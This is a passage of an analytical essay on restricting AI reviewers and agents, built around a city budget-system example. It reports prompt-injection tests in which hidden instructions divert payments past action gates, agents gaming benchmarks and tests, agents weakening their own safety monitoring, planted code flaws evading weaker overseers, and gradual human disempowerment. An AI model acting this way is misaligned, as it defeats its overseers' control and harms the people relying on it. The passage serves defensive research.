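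The two results for Progent may differ because of the models. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, whereas the later comparison used the smaller Gemma model both to do the tasks and to write the rules. A weaker model may well write rules that are too narrow. The later comparison also came from the developers of the competing system. With only 16 tasks, chance could explain both the difference between NOMOS and Progent and NOMOS's loss compared with no defence.

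Lost tasks are also an imperfect measure of false refusals. NOMOS refused only three calls in the 48 runs without attacks. Two were legitimate payments, and the third was a refund that the agent was about to send to the wrong account. The rest of the loss came from runs in which the gate refused nothing.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. Yu and colleagues report that, in CaMeL's main result, the agent completed 77 per cent of tasks with the system and 84 per cent without it. Across six configurations, completion fell by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures cover more than banking, so they can't be used to rank CaMeL against the other two systems.

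The cost of NOMOS depended even more on the kind of work, as the results for AgentDojo's four areas show.

| Area of work | Attacks that succeeded: no defence → NOMOS (per cent) | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence → NOMOS (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0 → 3.6 | 75.0 → 70.0 |
| Banking | 46.5 → 0.0 | 79.2 → 70.8 |
| Office work | 7.3 → 0.0 | 87.5 → 65.0 |
| Team messaging | 70.5 → 0.0 | 90.5 → 14.3 |

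Four of the five successful travel attacks only required the agent to say something, which a gate on actions doesn't cover. The collapse in team messaging happened because NOMOS's rules there mostly let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user has named. If a user asks for a summary of the article Bob posted, the agent can't open the link because the user hasn't typed it. The rule treats a malicious link in a message the same way.

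An earlier version of the messaging rules had a defect that left some tools unguarded. With that version, the agent completed 57.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Fixing the defect stopped all 15 attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed to 14.3 per cent. A city's budget system also acts largely on what it reads, such as invoices and requests from departments, so a rule like this could block much more of its ordinary work than one would expect from the banking figures.

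### A refused bill and a diverted payment

In the banking tests, the same rule is involved in a clear case of each kind of error. It allows payments only to recipients whom the account holder has named in the conversation or who already appear in the account's history.

In the first case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in the file, so the gate refuses the payment, which is a false refusal even though the gate applied the rule correctly. In the attacked version of the task, the file contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and the gate refuses that payment for the same reason. Outside the test, the agent could show the user the account number and the user could repeat it, so the mistake might take only one message to fix. Each test task consists of a single instruction, so the user has no chance to reply and the run counts as a failure.

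In the second case, the gate misses a harm. A hidden instruction tells the agent to send the attacker a payment whose description contains the account number of a friend with whom the user recently had pizza. The gate blocks payments to the attacker, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent then sent money to a known payee, nearly always the friend, for a total of 710 dollars. The rule allows such payments because the payee is in the account's history. When Llama 3.3, a larger open model, ran the agent, known payees received 41,250 dollars in 11 of 140 runs, including 40,000 dollars sent in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

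AgentDojo still records no successful attacks in these runs, because the attacker did not achieve the hidden instruction's goal. Yu and colleagues describe the diverted payments as permitted by the policy. The clause about recipients does permit them, but another clause forbids changes that the account holder never requested. NOMOS's version of that clause counts any payment to a known payee as requested, so it protects less than the written clause does.

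Changing the list of acceptable recipients can't fix both errors. If the gate accepted account numbers found in documents, the user could pay the bill, but an attacker could plant a false number and receive the money. If it stopped accepting payees from the account's history, it would block the diverted payments, but also an ordinary request to pay the rent as usual. The gate would have to check whether the user asked for this payment, which is closer to the open-ended judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

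### More evidence, more refusals

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested whether a reviewer with more information about a proposal makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The test used 16 add-on tools for AI agents, of which eight were harmless and eight were real tools altered to include hidden harmful behaviour. Logical rules determined whether each tool was rejected, admitted with restrictions or a warning, or admitted fully.

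| Evidence available to the rules | Harmful tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools restricted (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Also records of what the tools did in trial runs | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Also the source code | 7 | 2 | 6 |

With descriptions alone, the rules could not tell harmful tools from harmless ones. Trial runs helped them recognize both. The source code exposed one more harmful tool, but it also revealed powerful functions in harmless ones. For example, the rules rejected a genuine tool for controlling a computer's terminal because its code could run other programs and capture the screen, which an administrator may need to do.

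No harmless tool was fully admitted at any level of evidence. Counting only outright rejections would give zero false refusals for the middle row, even though all eight harmless tools were restricted. The city could face the same problem if its reviewer approved most reforms but attached limits that removed much of their benefit.

Ravindran and Deochake also gave a language model the same facts and written guidance, and its totals matched those of the logical rules in the last two rows. This is weak evidence because the test covered only 16 tools, but it suggests that the quality of the facts may matter more than whether a program or a model applies the rules.

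### Harms that somebody wrote down first

In a further test, Ravindran and Deochake's rules made the correct decision in all 20 situations where an agent tried to use a tool. The researchers had designed the situations together with the rules, and they accept that the perfect score shows only that the rules work as intended. They also warn that a system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

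All the tests share that limitation to some degree. Zheng and colleagues tried ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks whose instructions lead an agent to do something unsafe, such as copying passwords or wiping a system's settings. An AI system read each task beforehand and wrote rules for it. ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it, but its rules also fired on 16 per cent of the tasks the agent had already handled safely. The task descriptions often named the dangerous files and commands, which made good rules easier to write. The budget system's proposals would not come with a description of the harm they might do.

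AgentDojo has no written policies, so NOMOS supplies its own for AgentDojo's four areas. It acknowledges that several clauses outside banking name exactly what the attacks target. Its airline and shop results are less open to this objection, because those policies came with the test and nobody wrote them with attacks in mind. Even there, a violation counts only if it breaches a clause that somebody had already turned into a rule.

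Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, shows that a single list of checks can miss many faults. Huang examined 456 recorded conversations between an AI agent and simulated customers of a telephone company. The benchmark failed 231 of them because the agent had not achieved the required result. Checking the conversations against 19 rules from the company's policy raised the number with a known fault to 391. One rule forbids restoring a phone line after the records show that its contract has ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 conversations, 22 of which the benchmark had scored as successes.

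The rules also had gaps. In one conversation, the agent looked up a customer's data use twice, found the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, and said plenty was left. It then sold the customer an extra gigabyte for two dollars. The policy required the agent to check the customer's use and the price first and to sell no more than two gigabytes at a time. The agent did all of that, so the sale broke no rule. A further check on whether the agent's findings supported its actions caught the sale.

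None of the methods in Huang's study found a fault in 49 of the conversations. Huang does not count these as compliant, because each method detects only the failures it was built to look for. An independent audit could find other failures. The city could have its auditor read a random sample of approved proposals a year later, without the list of criteria, and record any harm they had done. In the first illustration, the reviewer approves 928 proposals a year, and 16 of them do harm. A random sample of 100 would have about a one-in-six chance of missing all 16.

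## Who writes the criteria and who may change them

If the city's auditor finds harm among the approved proposals, somebody has to rewrite the criteria that allowed it, and the new wording will determine what the reviewer stops. A restricted mandate therefore moves judgement from the reviewer to whoever writes the specification. The reviewer applies condition C by comparing two numbers. A person chose the limit of 50,000 euros rather than 5,000 and decided that it should cover transfers, and anyone who can change that figure has more power over the city's money than the reviewer does.

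This is a fair objection to restricted mandates. How much it matters depends on how well people can write criteria and how hard it is for the wrong person, or an AI system, to change them.

### Three ways a criterion can fail

A criterion can be wrong as written. Suppose the council wants no automated payment above 50,000 euros including tax, but the drafter applies the limit to the price before tax. At a tax rate of 19 per cent, the software can pay out 59,500 euros. Strict enforcement only repeats the mistake. As Ciliberto and colleagues put it, enforcing a contract's clauses cannot repair an agreement that is wrong. A few worked examples will often expose this kind of error before the criterion takes effect, and here one invoice with tax would be enough.

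A proposer can also satisfy a criterion while defeating its purpose. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The new version passed its tests but was useless. Whoever wrote the tests probably assumed that a database would store its data. In contracts between people, implied terms fill this kind of gap.

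Formal proof doesn't rule this out. AI agents built a database called GenDB-V, whose developers describe it as fully verified and 22 to 61 times as fast as two established systems. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) points out that one of those systems, Umbra, runs the benchmark's 22 queries in about 540 milliseconds, of which about 280 milliseconds go to moving the data through memory. No engine that reads the data in the ordinary way could therefore be 22 times as fast. The largest gains came from structures that the agents prepared for individual benchmark queries while loading the data.

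GenDB-V also has a plainer mode, which is about three times as fast as its rivals. In this mode, the agents had written their knowledge of the benchmark's data generator into the code. For example, the generator gives the tenth order the number 34, so the code can calculate where order 34 is stored instead of searching for it. The code checks its assumptions about the generator, so its answers may well be correct. But people use benchmarks to predict how fast a database will be on their own data, and a company's order numbers are unlikely to follow the generator's formula.

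Criteria work better when they state their purpose as a condition on the result. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always returns exactly the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, but no change could go in until the proof worked again, so an agent could not gain speed by throwing data away. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 for a version written in Rust, although other libraries were faster still. The equivalent condition for the database would be that users can read back every confirmed record after a restart. Even lean-zip's condition would hold for a program that left every file uncompressed, so its developers still have to measure what the program achieves.

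Criteria also go out of date. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a repair that costs 45,000 euros today will cost about 60,500 in ten years, and condition C will block a payment it was meant to allow. An outdated criterion can also miss harms. A rule that accepts any payment order with an elliptic-curve signature may no longer be safe, if Valsorda read the December 2026 advisory correctly. The city can deal with rising prices by giving each criterion a review date, but after a sudden discovery it needs somebody authorised to change the criterion the same day.

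### From a policy document to a formal criterion

City officials write policies in ordinary language, and few of them can write Lean. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, have a language model do most of the translation. In the strictest version of their system, the model produces three things in turn:

1. It writes a formal specification of the policy in Lean.
2. It writes verifiers, small programs that check whether an agent's work satisfies the rules in the specification.
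3. It writes proofs, which Lean checks, that each verifier gives the right verdict on its rule in every case.

A person then has to check only the specification, because the proofs cover the verifiers' code. While an agent works, each verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". After a "false", the agent receives an explanation and tries again. If it uses up its retries (the researchers allowed five), the system returns no solution. On a set of telephone-company tasks, verifiers generated from the written policy raised the completion rate of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, from 32 to 87 per cent.

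Only the person who checks the specification can catch a mistranslation. In one case, a language model reversed a telephone company's rule on overdue bills. A proof of this kind would have confirmed that the verifier matched the reversed rule.

Translating a policy into a specification sometimes involves decisions too. Bhat and colleagues mention policies such as "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". A drafter who turns the first into a two-minute limit is setting policy, so somebody with authority over the policy should approve the number. Reviewers should also compare the specification with the original document clause by clause, in case the model left one out.

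The verifiers also need facts. They can read a payment's amount directly from the agent's request, but the system uses a language model to extract facts from the agent's reasoning. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in that step, so Bhat and colleagues let an administrator review the extraction instructions as well as the specification. If a fact is missing, the verdict is "unknown", which does not count as a violation while the agent is still working. Before an irreversible payment, the city would do better to treat "unknown" as a refusal.

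### An appointed expert

No formula determines whether a hotel suits a family. For requirements like this, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties to a proof-carrying contract appoint an expert. The expert is a procedure the parties fix when they sign, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. In the paper's travel contract, one expert is an AI model that rates hotels from photos and reviews, so the proof checker never has to assess a hotel.

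This brings judgement back, but on a much narrower question than whether the whole trip is a good idea. The agent cannot choose a more lenient expert or reword the question. But the expert's mistakes count as facts under the contract, so if it gives an 8 to a hotel above a nightclub, the agent can book that hotel with a valid proof.

The expert's rating also depends on the evidence it receives. The contract returns the recorded rating when the hotel and evidence are the same, so a hotel could apparently get a new rating by uploading better photos. An agency with access to the same model and prompt could test photos privately until one set earned a 7. Fixing the judge in advance stops the agent from picking a judge that will give the verdict it wants, but it also lets a proposer tailor evidence to that judge.

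The city might appoint an expert to decide whether a payment is urgent. It should give the expert the invoice and the supplier's contract but not the budget system's explanation. A wrong verdict can't do much damage if an "urgent" verdict only moves a payment to the front of the queue and leaves the 50,000-euro limit in place.

The travel contract lasts 30 days, so its expert has little time to become outdated. A city's criteria might outlast several generations of AI models. A new model may give different verdicts on the same prompt, so the city should treat replacing an expert as changing the criterion, and require the same approval as for a change to its wording.

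### Comparing permissions before and after a change

An agent that is repeatedly blocked by a rule has a reason to ask for a different one. NVIDIA's OpenShell software runs AI agents in sandboxes and denies them network access unless a policy allows it. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, a blocked agent can draft a narrow new rule, such as one that lets a single program update files in a project's documentation folder. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the draft, and after a rejection the agent can submit a narrower one. The developer approves the rule itself and uses the agent's reasons only as background.

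Developers who receive many such requests may stop reading the rules closely, or rely on the agent's account of them. OpenShell's developers therefore proposed a policy prover, a program that works out for itself what a change would allow. Write A(P) for the set of actions that policy P permits. A change from P to P′ gives the agent nothing new if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A logic solver, like the one in Progent, tests this by searching for an action that P′ permits and P does not. If the city raised its limit from 50,000 to 60,000 euros, the solver might return a payment of 55,000 euros. If there is no such action, the solver proves that none exists. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) calls this a containment query and traces the approach to earlier work on cloud permissions at Amazon.

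OpenShell's team is also adopting Cedar, a policy language. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives one reason: comparing two Cedar policies is decidable. A policy language can avoid the limit Turing proved for arbitrary programs by restricting what policies can express.

The prover makes some automatic approvals possible. In *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (2026), zredlined, an OpenShell developer, presents a prototype that approves a change without a person if the prover finds none of four things:

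- access to a range of network addresses where cloud providers often hand out login credentials;
- access to a site where the agent has a credential, through a program whose traffic OpenShell cannot inspect;
- the use of a credential at an address where that program could not use one before;
- a new kind of request, such as writing where the program could only read, at an address where it already had a credential.

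In a demonstration, a coding agent first requested to read a public file, which required no credential, and the system approved this in about a second. The agent then requested to write a file to a GitHub project. The prover flagged a new use of a credential, so the request waited for approval, which a script gave in place of a person. The run took a little over a minute. In August 2026, OpenShell's researchers followed this with an adversarial prototype of automatic approval for long-running agents.

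The prover establishes what a change allows, and a person or an AI reviewer judges whether the task calls for it. OpenShell's developers decided against having the prover grade how dangerous a change is, because permission to write may be routine for an agent that publishes software and alarming for one that is only supposed to analyse data. They also rejected letting a language model decide alone.

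Even so, the first approval in the demonstration loosened the policy by letting the agent reach a new site. The prover reported nothing because none of its four checks covers a new destination by itself. An agent with confidential files might send them out through a site that needs no credential. The automatic approval is therefore only as good as the four checks, which are criteria somebody wrote.

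In a broader arrangement, people would set an outer boundary and the permissions inside it could change automatically. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a prover that either shows a policy's permissions stay within the operator's boundaries or names an action that exceeds them. The council could set the boundary at 200 euros for refunds to residents who had paid the city twice. The budget system could then get permission for the 30-euro parking refund without waiting for an official, while a request for a 5,000-euro refund would go to a person.

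### Tightening and loosening

A simpler rule for amendments, close to Progent's default, is that software may tighten the limits by itself, but only a person may loosen them. *Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) recommends a similar rule for an Anthropic agent that can approve changes to a project's code under a policy file the team writes. The rule would let automatic classifiers add human reviewers to a change but never remove them. If a classifier makes a mistake, the team loses some time but keeps all the human review it asked for.

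The rule needs a reliable test of which changes tighten the criteria, because the wording can mislead. Suppose someone tidies the city's definition of "transfer" by deleting a phrase about invoices. The edit may look harmless, but it lets the 400,000-euro invoice through. Comparing the permitted actions before and after the edit would reveal this. If a change permits some new actions and forbids some old ones, it neither simply tightens nor simply loosens the criteria, and a person should decide.

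Removing a permission can also weaken oversight. If the budget system revoked the finance official's permission to halt payments, the software would allow fewer actions, but the city would be less safe. Automatic tightening should therefore apply only to the budget system's own permissions. A person must approve any change that expands or reduces its supervisors' powers.

Restrictions that software can add but only people can remove tend to pile up. Suppose a monitor adds ten a year and each wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless proposals. If the restrictions don't overlap, after three years they block 15 per cent, or 144 of the 960 harmless proposals in the earlier illustration. The city could have automatic restrictions expire after 30 days unless an official confirms them. Expiry loosens the limits without anyone's involvement, but only back to a version that people had already approved.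 An attacker might wait for the expiry date, so a restriction that responds to an actual attack should stay until someone has investigated the attack.

Restricting the reviewer's vetoes doesn't work if a proposer can treat an ordinary instruction as permission to change the criteria. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. A request to clear the backlog of invoices by Friday should never count as permission to raise the payment limit, even if that would speed up the work. The city needs a written list of who may change each criterion, and the payment software should accept changes only from those people's accounts.

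In OpenShell's prototype, automatic approval is off unless an operator turns it on, and the software logs each automatic approval along with the setting that allowed it. During code review, a colleague noticed that an operator who mistyped "auto" as "autom" would get no error message. The software treated the unknown word as "manual", so the typo could not turn on automatic approval. The developers kept the fallback to "manual" and added an error message.

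Protecting the criteria alone may not be enough. Mawer criticises the starter policy for Anthropic's approval agent because it doesn't protect the files that steer a team's agents. If one AI system can edit those files and another can approve the edit, they can change how future agents behave without changing the approval policy. The city would have to protect the 50,000-euro limit and, just as carefully, its budget system's standing instructions, the prompts of any appointed expert and the software that reads the bank's records.

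### Criteria drafted by the strongest system

The most capable AI system available will often be the best at drafting formal criteria, and Bhat and colleagues use frontier models for this. But if people cannot judge that system's proposals, they may not be able to judge its criteria either. Flawed criteria may also do more damage than a flawed proposal, because every later proposal can pass through the same gap.

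The best reply is that people can review criteria once, slowly and in public, whereas proposals arrive continuously. Suppose the city spends 600 hours reviewing criteria that stay in force for three years. With 1,000 proposals a year, that comes to 12 minutes per proposal. At 10,000 proposals a year, spending 12 minutes on each would take 2,000 hours a year, but the criteria would still need only 600 hours every three years. Ciliberto and colleagues would spread the work further by letting many contracts share reviewed templates for common matters such as payments and bookings.

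A public review also brings in people who know things the drafters don't. A clerk who handles invoices between departments might quickly notice that condition C omits these invoices. Publishing the criteria shows dishonest suppliers the gaps too, but a capable proposer would find many of them anyway by observing what the reviewer refuses.

The reply holds only if the criteria rarely change. If the city amends them 50 times a year and each amendment needs 20 hours of review, that takes 1,000 hours a year. Officials under that pressure will start approving amendments as quickly as they once approved transfers. An outer boundary that rarely changes, with automatic adjustments inside it, reduces the number of slow reviews. But people must get the boundary right, because nobody will look closely at the adjustments inside it.

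More time doesn't help reviewers who cannot understand what they are reading. The city can require the drafter to prove short, readable consequences of a long specification, as Sistla and colleagues did for Tether's policy. It can also assign the drafting to a different AI system from the one that must meet the criteria, although two similar models may overlook the same gap.

People are also better at recognising a harmful plan than at imagining one. Before the criteria take effect, the city could ask a competing AI system to find a harmful plan that meets all of them. Officials who would never have thought of internal invoices can see at once what is wrong with an automatic payment of 400,000 euros between departments. Finding no such plan is weaker evidence about the criteria than finding one, especially if the system that later submits proposals is more capable than the one that searched.

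## Harms spread over many approved proposals

A competing AI system that searches for a single harmful plan won't find harm that builds up over many plans. Suppose the city adds condition D, which bars any proposal from handing the budget system more than 1 per cent of the decisions that people still make. Each proposal hands over 0.5 per cent of those decisions. One automates parking refunds, another automates the ordering of road salt, and each saves money and passes. After 200 approvals, people make only about 37 per cent (0.995²⁰⁰) of the decisions they made at the start. The reviewer has applied its criteria correctly every time, and nobody can identify a single approval as the mistake.

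### How a society could lose influence in small steps

Kulveit and colleagues think that whole societies could lose influence in this way. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need human labour, so they benefit from keeping people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. In the United States, for example, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. This dependence on labour is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

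AI weakens both channels when it does the work better or more cheaply than people. A company that keeps people in every decision loses business to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like some states funded by oil. Harmful ideologies used to die out when they ruined the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep spreading them after those communities are gone.

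Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy, or culture to correct the state, can cause trouble elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on the state while the state no longer depends on their taxes. This can happen while every AI system follows its instructions, so a reviewer that compares each proposal with a specification would find no reason to refuse any of them.

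The city has only one budget system, so competition may matter less there. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with a correctly specified aim of human welfare could lead to the same outcome, with people in charge in name only. Such an aim gives very little weight to people losing the power to overrule the system.

### How strongly people would push back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that people would still own the capital when wages disappeared, and could tax whatever AI systems earned. Power would then collect in the hands of a few owners and officials, but humanity as a whole would keep it. The notes include a guess that a world where everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This changes little for the city's reviewer,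 because if residents lose their influence to the three people who configure the budget system, no single proposal will show that either.

The critic also expects slow harms to leave time for a response, with help from better AI. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* makes the related objection that the scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but leaves out feedback that slows it, such as protest and organised resistance. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name although the King doesn't set them, which shows that formal authority can outlast real influence. But English kings lost much of that influence visibly, through civil war and revolution, which is some evidence for the objection.

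Time helps only while people can still reverse decisions. Once nobody in the finance office can assess a transfer, residents may notice the loss and vote against it, but still wait years for officials who can do the work. The critic also sketches a version of the scenario that they found "more convincing than I expected", in which many AI companies compete, customers come to prefer systems that play down long-term risks, and the people who want truthful ones become a shrinking minority. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard people would push back, which neither has measured.

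In *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant argues that corrigibility would solve the problem without a social remedy. A corrigible AI system is, roughly, one that helps people to correct it. Such a budget system might warn the council without being asked after the fiftieth proposal. The city can't count on that, because it has a reviewer in case the proposing system falls short.

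### A cap on the running total

The city could add up the losses and have the software refuse any proposal that would bring the total since the first day above 10 per cent. After 21 approvals, people still make 90.01 per cent of the original decisions. The 22nd would leave them with 89.56 per cent, so the software refuses it. This policy depends on past events, but a gate can enforce it by storing one number. The limit also removes the advantage of splitting a large change into a dozen small ones.

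The city must measure the allowance from a fixed start date. If it instead grants a new allowance of 10 per cent of the remaining decisions every January, people keep only about 35 per cent of their original decisions after ten years. The allowance must also cover all the city's AI systems together, since people could lose half their decisions to five systems with 10 per cent each.

A cap causes false refusals too. The first 21 proposals of the year may use up the allowance on minor changes, so the 22nd is refused even if it is the best. The city could let the budget system make room for new proposals by handing decisions back, which would at least force it to prioritise. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more benefit a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a city that keeps to its cap may see its neighbours cut taxes.

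### Whether a share of decisions measures control

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, does not treat deference to AI as disempowering in itself. It depends partly on whether the deference distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that people routinely delegate while keeping the power to change objectives, rules and authority. A council that automates every routine payment but can quickly rewrite the payment rules may have more control than one that approves each payment on the system's advice.

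So the human share of decisions can move in the opposite direction to human control. A proposer that needs room under the cap has a reason to raise the share while reducing control. Suppose people make all 1,000 decisions counted in a year, and the budget system then takes over the 200 most important. The human share drops to 80 per cent. The system then asks officials to confirm 1,000 stationery orders that used to go through automatically and that nobody had counted as decisions. People now make 1,800 of 2,000 decisions, and their share rises to 90 per cent.

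Weighting decisions by the money involved would prevent that trick, but the count would still credit officials with decisions even if the system's recommendations were so persuasive that officials always accepted them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats a person's reliance on an adviser as a quantity that the adviser can change. A cap based on how critically officials read recommendations today may therefore protect much less in three years. If developers reward the budget system for approved proposals, this could happen without the system planning it.

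Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can follow it. They acknowledge that many of the systems being measured lack an external reference point, and they leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. These measures could be useful as statistics, but as limits on a capable proposer they have the same weakness as the city's count.

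A test of what people can still do would be harder to game than a measure of the share of decisions they make. The city's auditor could add 40 flawed budget transfers a year to the officials' queue and count how many they stop. If they stop 34 in the first year and 15 in the fourth, the city has lost control, even if officials make the same share of decisions as before. No single proposal causes that fall, so the result can't serve as a condition on one proposal, but the city could freeze all further handovers whenever officials stop fewer than 30. The auditor would have to keep the flawed transfers secret from the budget system, which could otherwise point them out to the officials.

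### When separate guarantees add up

A city with several AI systems needs to know whether limits that hold for each system also hold for all of them together. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a theorem about this for proof-carrying contracts. They package tools into modules. Each module has its own records, a model of what its tools can do, and proofs that the model leaves nothing out and that the records stay true to the world. A contract that combines several modules inherits these guarantees under two main conditions:

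- The modules describe separate resources and keep separate records.
- Using one module changes nothing in another beyond what the other already allows for while it is idle.

A hotel may collect an earlier payment while the agent is making a new booking. This is harmless if the payment module is designed for charges to arrive at any time.

The theorem doesn't supply the overall limit. Suppose two payment providers each keep their charges, a₁ and a₂, within reserved amounts b₁ and b₂. The total stays within a budget B if the contract also requires

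b₁ + b₂ ≤ B.

Without that line, two providers that each respect a limit of 2,000 euros can together spend 4,000. Similarly, somebody has to think of writing a clause that adds up the decisions all the city's systems have taken over.

Human control also tends to break the first condition. The budget and purchasing systems may use different databases, but both rely on the same dozen finance officials as a fallback. When the budget system takes over transfers, the officials get less practice, which weakens the purchasing system's fallback even though no one changed it. Ciliberto and colleagues point to other methods for shared resources but don't develop them. Their construction covers one agent under one contract, and they warn that a contract can serve its parties while harming others. Every department could have a sound contract with its own agent while the residents, who signed none of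 them, lose influence.

Gates can also interfere with each other on a single action. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, simulated a purchasing agent whose orders pass through three gates, for authority, budget and the quality of the evidence. Some gates correct an order instead of blocking it. One order, worth 31.06, was below the authority limit of 35.54 until the evidence gate replaced a wrong unit cost, which raised its value to 40.02. If each gate checks only once, on the original figures, this order goes out over the limit. In one run of 10,164 decisions, 239 orders went out over the limit this way. Besanson deliberately set the limits between the original and corrected values, so the count doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

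The remedy is to run every gate again on the corrected order. With that change, no executed order broke a limit in any of 30 runs. Swapping two of the corrections changed the result in 86 of 243 test cases, so the city would also have to specify their sequence in its policy. The three gates must keep separate vetoes, because if each scores an order 0 or 1 and a total of 2 is enough for approval, two gates can outvote the third.

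Besanson's guarantee covers single actions, not sequences of them. A combination of gates catches only the kinds of fault that at least one of the gates catches alone. Ten gates that each examine one proposal at a time will therefore miss a loss spread over 200 proposals unless one of them also keeps a running total of losses.

The simulation also shows how a reference point can become wrong. The evidence gate corrects suspicious values using earlier ones it accepted. When it accepted a wrong but plausible value, it later used that value to "correct" others, on average 14.7 times per run in the daily ordering task. Requiring three consistent readings before trusting a value cut the average to 0.2. This rule works for isolated errors, but small changes in one direction can each look consistent with the last. If the city judges what is normal by its recent approvals, its standard will shift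 as the loss grows.

### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a way for weaker AI systems to hold a stronger one to a chosen rate of harm. The stronger system scores several possible actions by usefulness, U. One of them is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score the same actions, and the penalty Δ adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline. The system takes the action with the highest value of

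U − λΔ,

where λ sets how much the overseers' concern counts. After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1, α is the target and η is a step size. A harmful step makes the system more cautious, and harmless ones gradually relax it.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss per step settles at or below the target, even when an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires that the baseline never causes a loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the baseline.

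The method was tested on 300 software repairs. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers, running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, each read a patch and four random files. With a target of 5 per cent, 5.0 per cent of the chosen patches had a planted flaw, compared with 55.0 per cent when the system always took the most thorough patch. But most of the stronger agent's usefulness was lost. The share of problems solved fell from 29.0 to 14.3 per cent, and always taking the most cautious patch would have solved 12.0 per cent.

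This is a limit on a rate, so the permitted total grows with the number of steps. A target of 5 per cent allows 15 flawed patches in 300 and 150 in 3,000. If the city defined the loss as the share of decisions each proposal handed over and set a target of 0.5 per cent, its 200 proposals would meet the target exactly.

The method also learns only from losses that somebody observes. In the experiment, the researchers knew which patches had a planted flaw. If no single approval does visible harm, every observed loss is zero, λ falls, and the system becomes less cautious while people lose influence. Overman and Bayati extend the proof to delayed losses, but a long delay makes the bound useless at first. For example, if a harm appears three years and 3,000 proposals later, the bound on the average loss is above 100 per cent for the first 1,000 proposals.

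The baseline also moves. After 100 approvals, doing nothing means leaving people with 61 per cent of their original decisions, so the next proposal again looks like a small departure. The method suits frequent mistakes that show up quickly, such as payments to the wrong department. Overman and Bayati consider it less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A running total from a fixed date gives the city a firmer limit on accumulated influence.

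### Who would notice

A restricted reviewer can't object to a loss that its criteria don't cover, and a running total tracks only the measure that somebody chose. This is a strong argument for a separate body with a wide remit to examine the approved proposals together. It could hand decisions back to people on any ground it found convincing. Meeting once a year wouldn't be enough. If the budget system wins 200 approvals a year, people could go from making all the decisions to making 37 per cent of them between two meetings. With the cap, the body would meet after 21 approvals. The share of decisions that people make needn't be a good measure of their control for this purpose, because it would only trigger the meeting.

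Giving the AI reviewer itself an open-ended mandate might achieve much less. If it judges proposals one at a time, it sees the same half per cent each time. To refuse the 22nd, it needs a reason it didn't have for the 21st, and the proposer can cite 21 precedents. In the debate experiments described earlier, a single expert's argument lowered an AI judge's accuracy. A reviewer with a record of all the approvals would have a better chance, but it could pass that record to the separate body as advice without a wider veto.

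People may not notice either. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural loss is hard to notice because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. Residents who grow up with an automated budget may think the finance official is outdated, and an AI reviewer trained on what those residents write would probably agree. The separate body should therefore record, before the first approval, what officials can do and what residents can contest. Residents may also change their minds for good reasons, so the body should not treat every change since the first year as a loss. It should be able to revise the record, but only in public and never in response to a proposal from the budget system.
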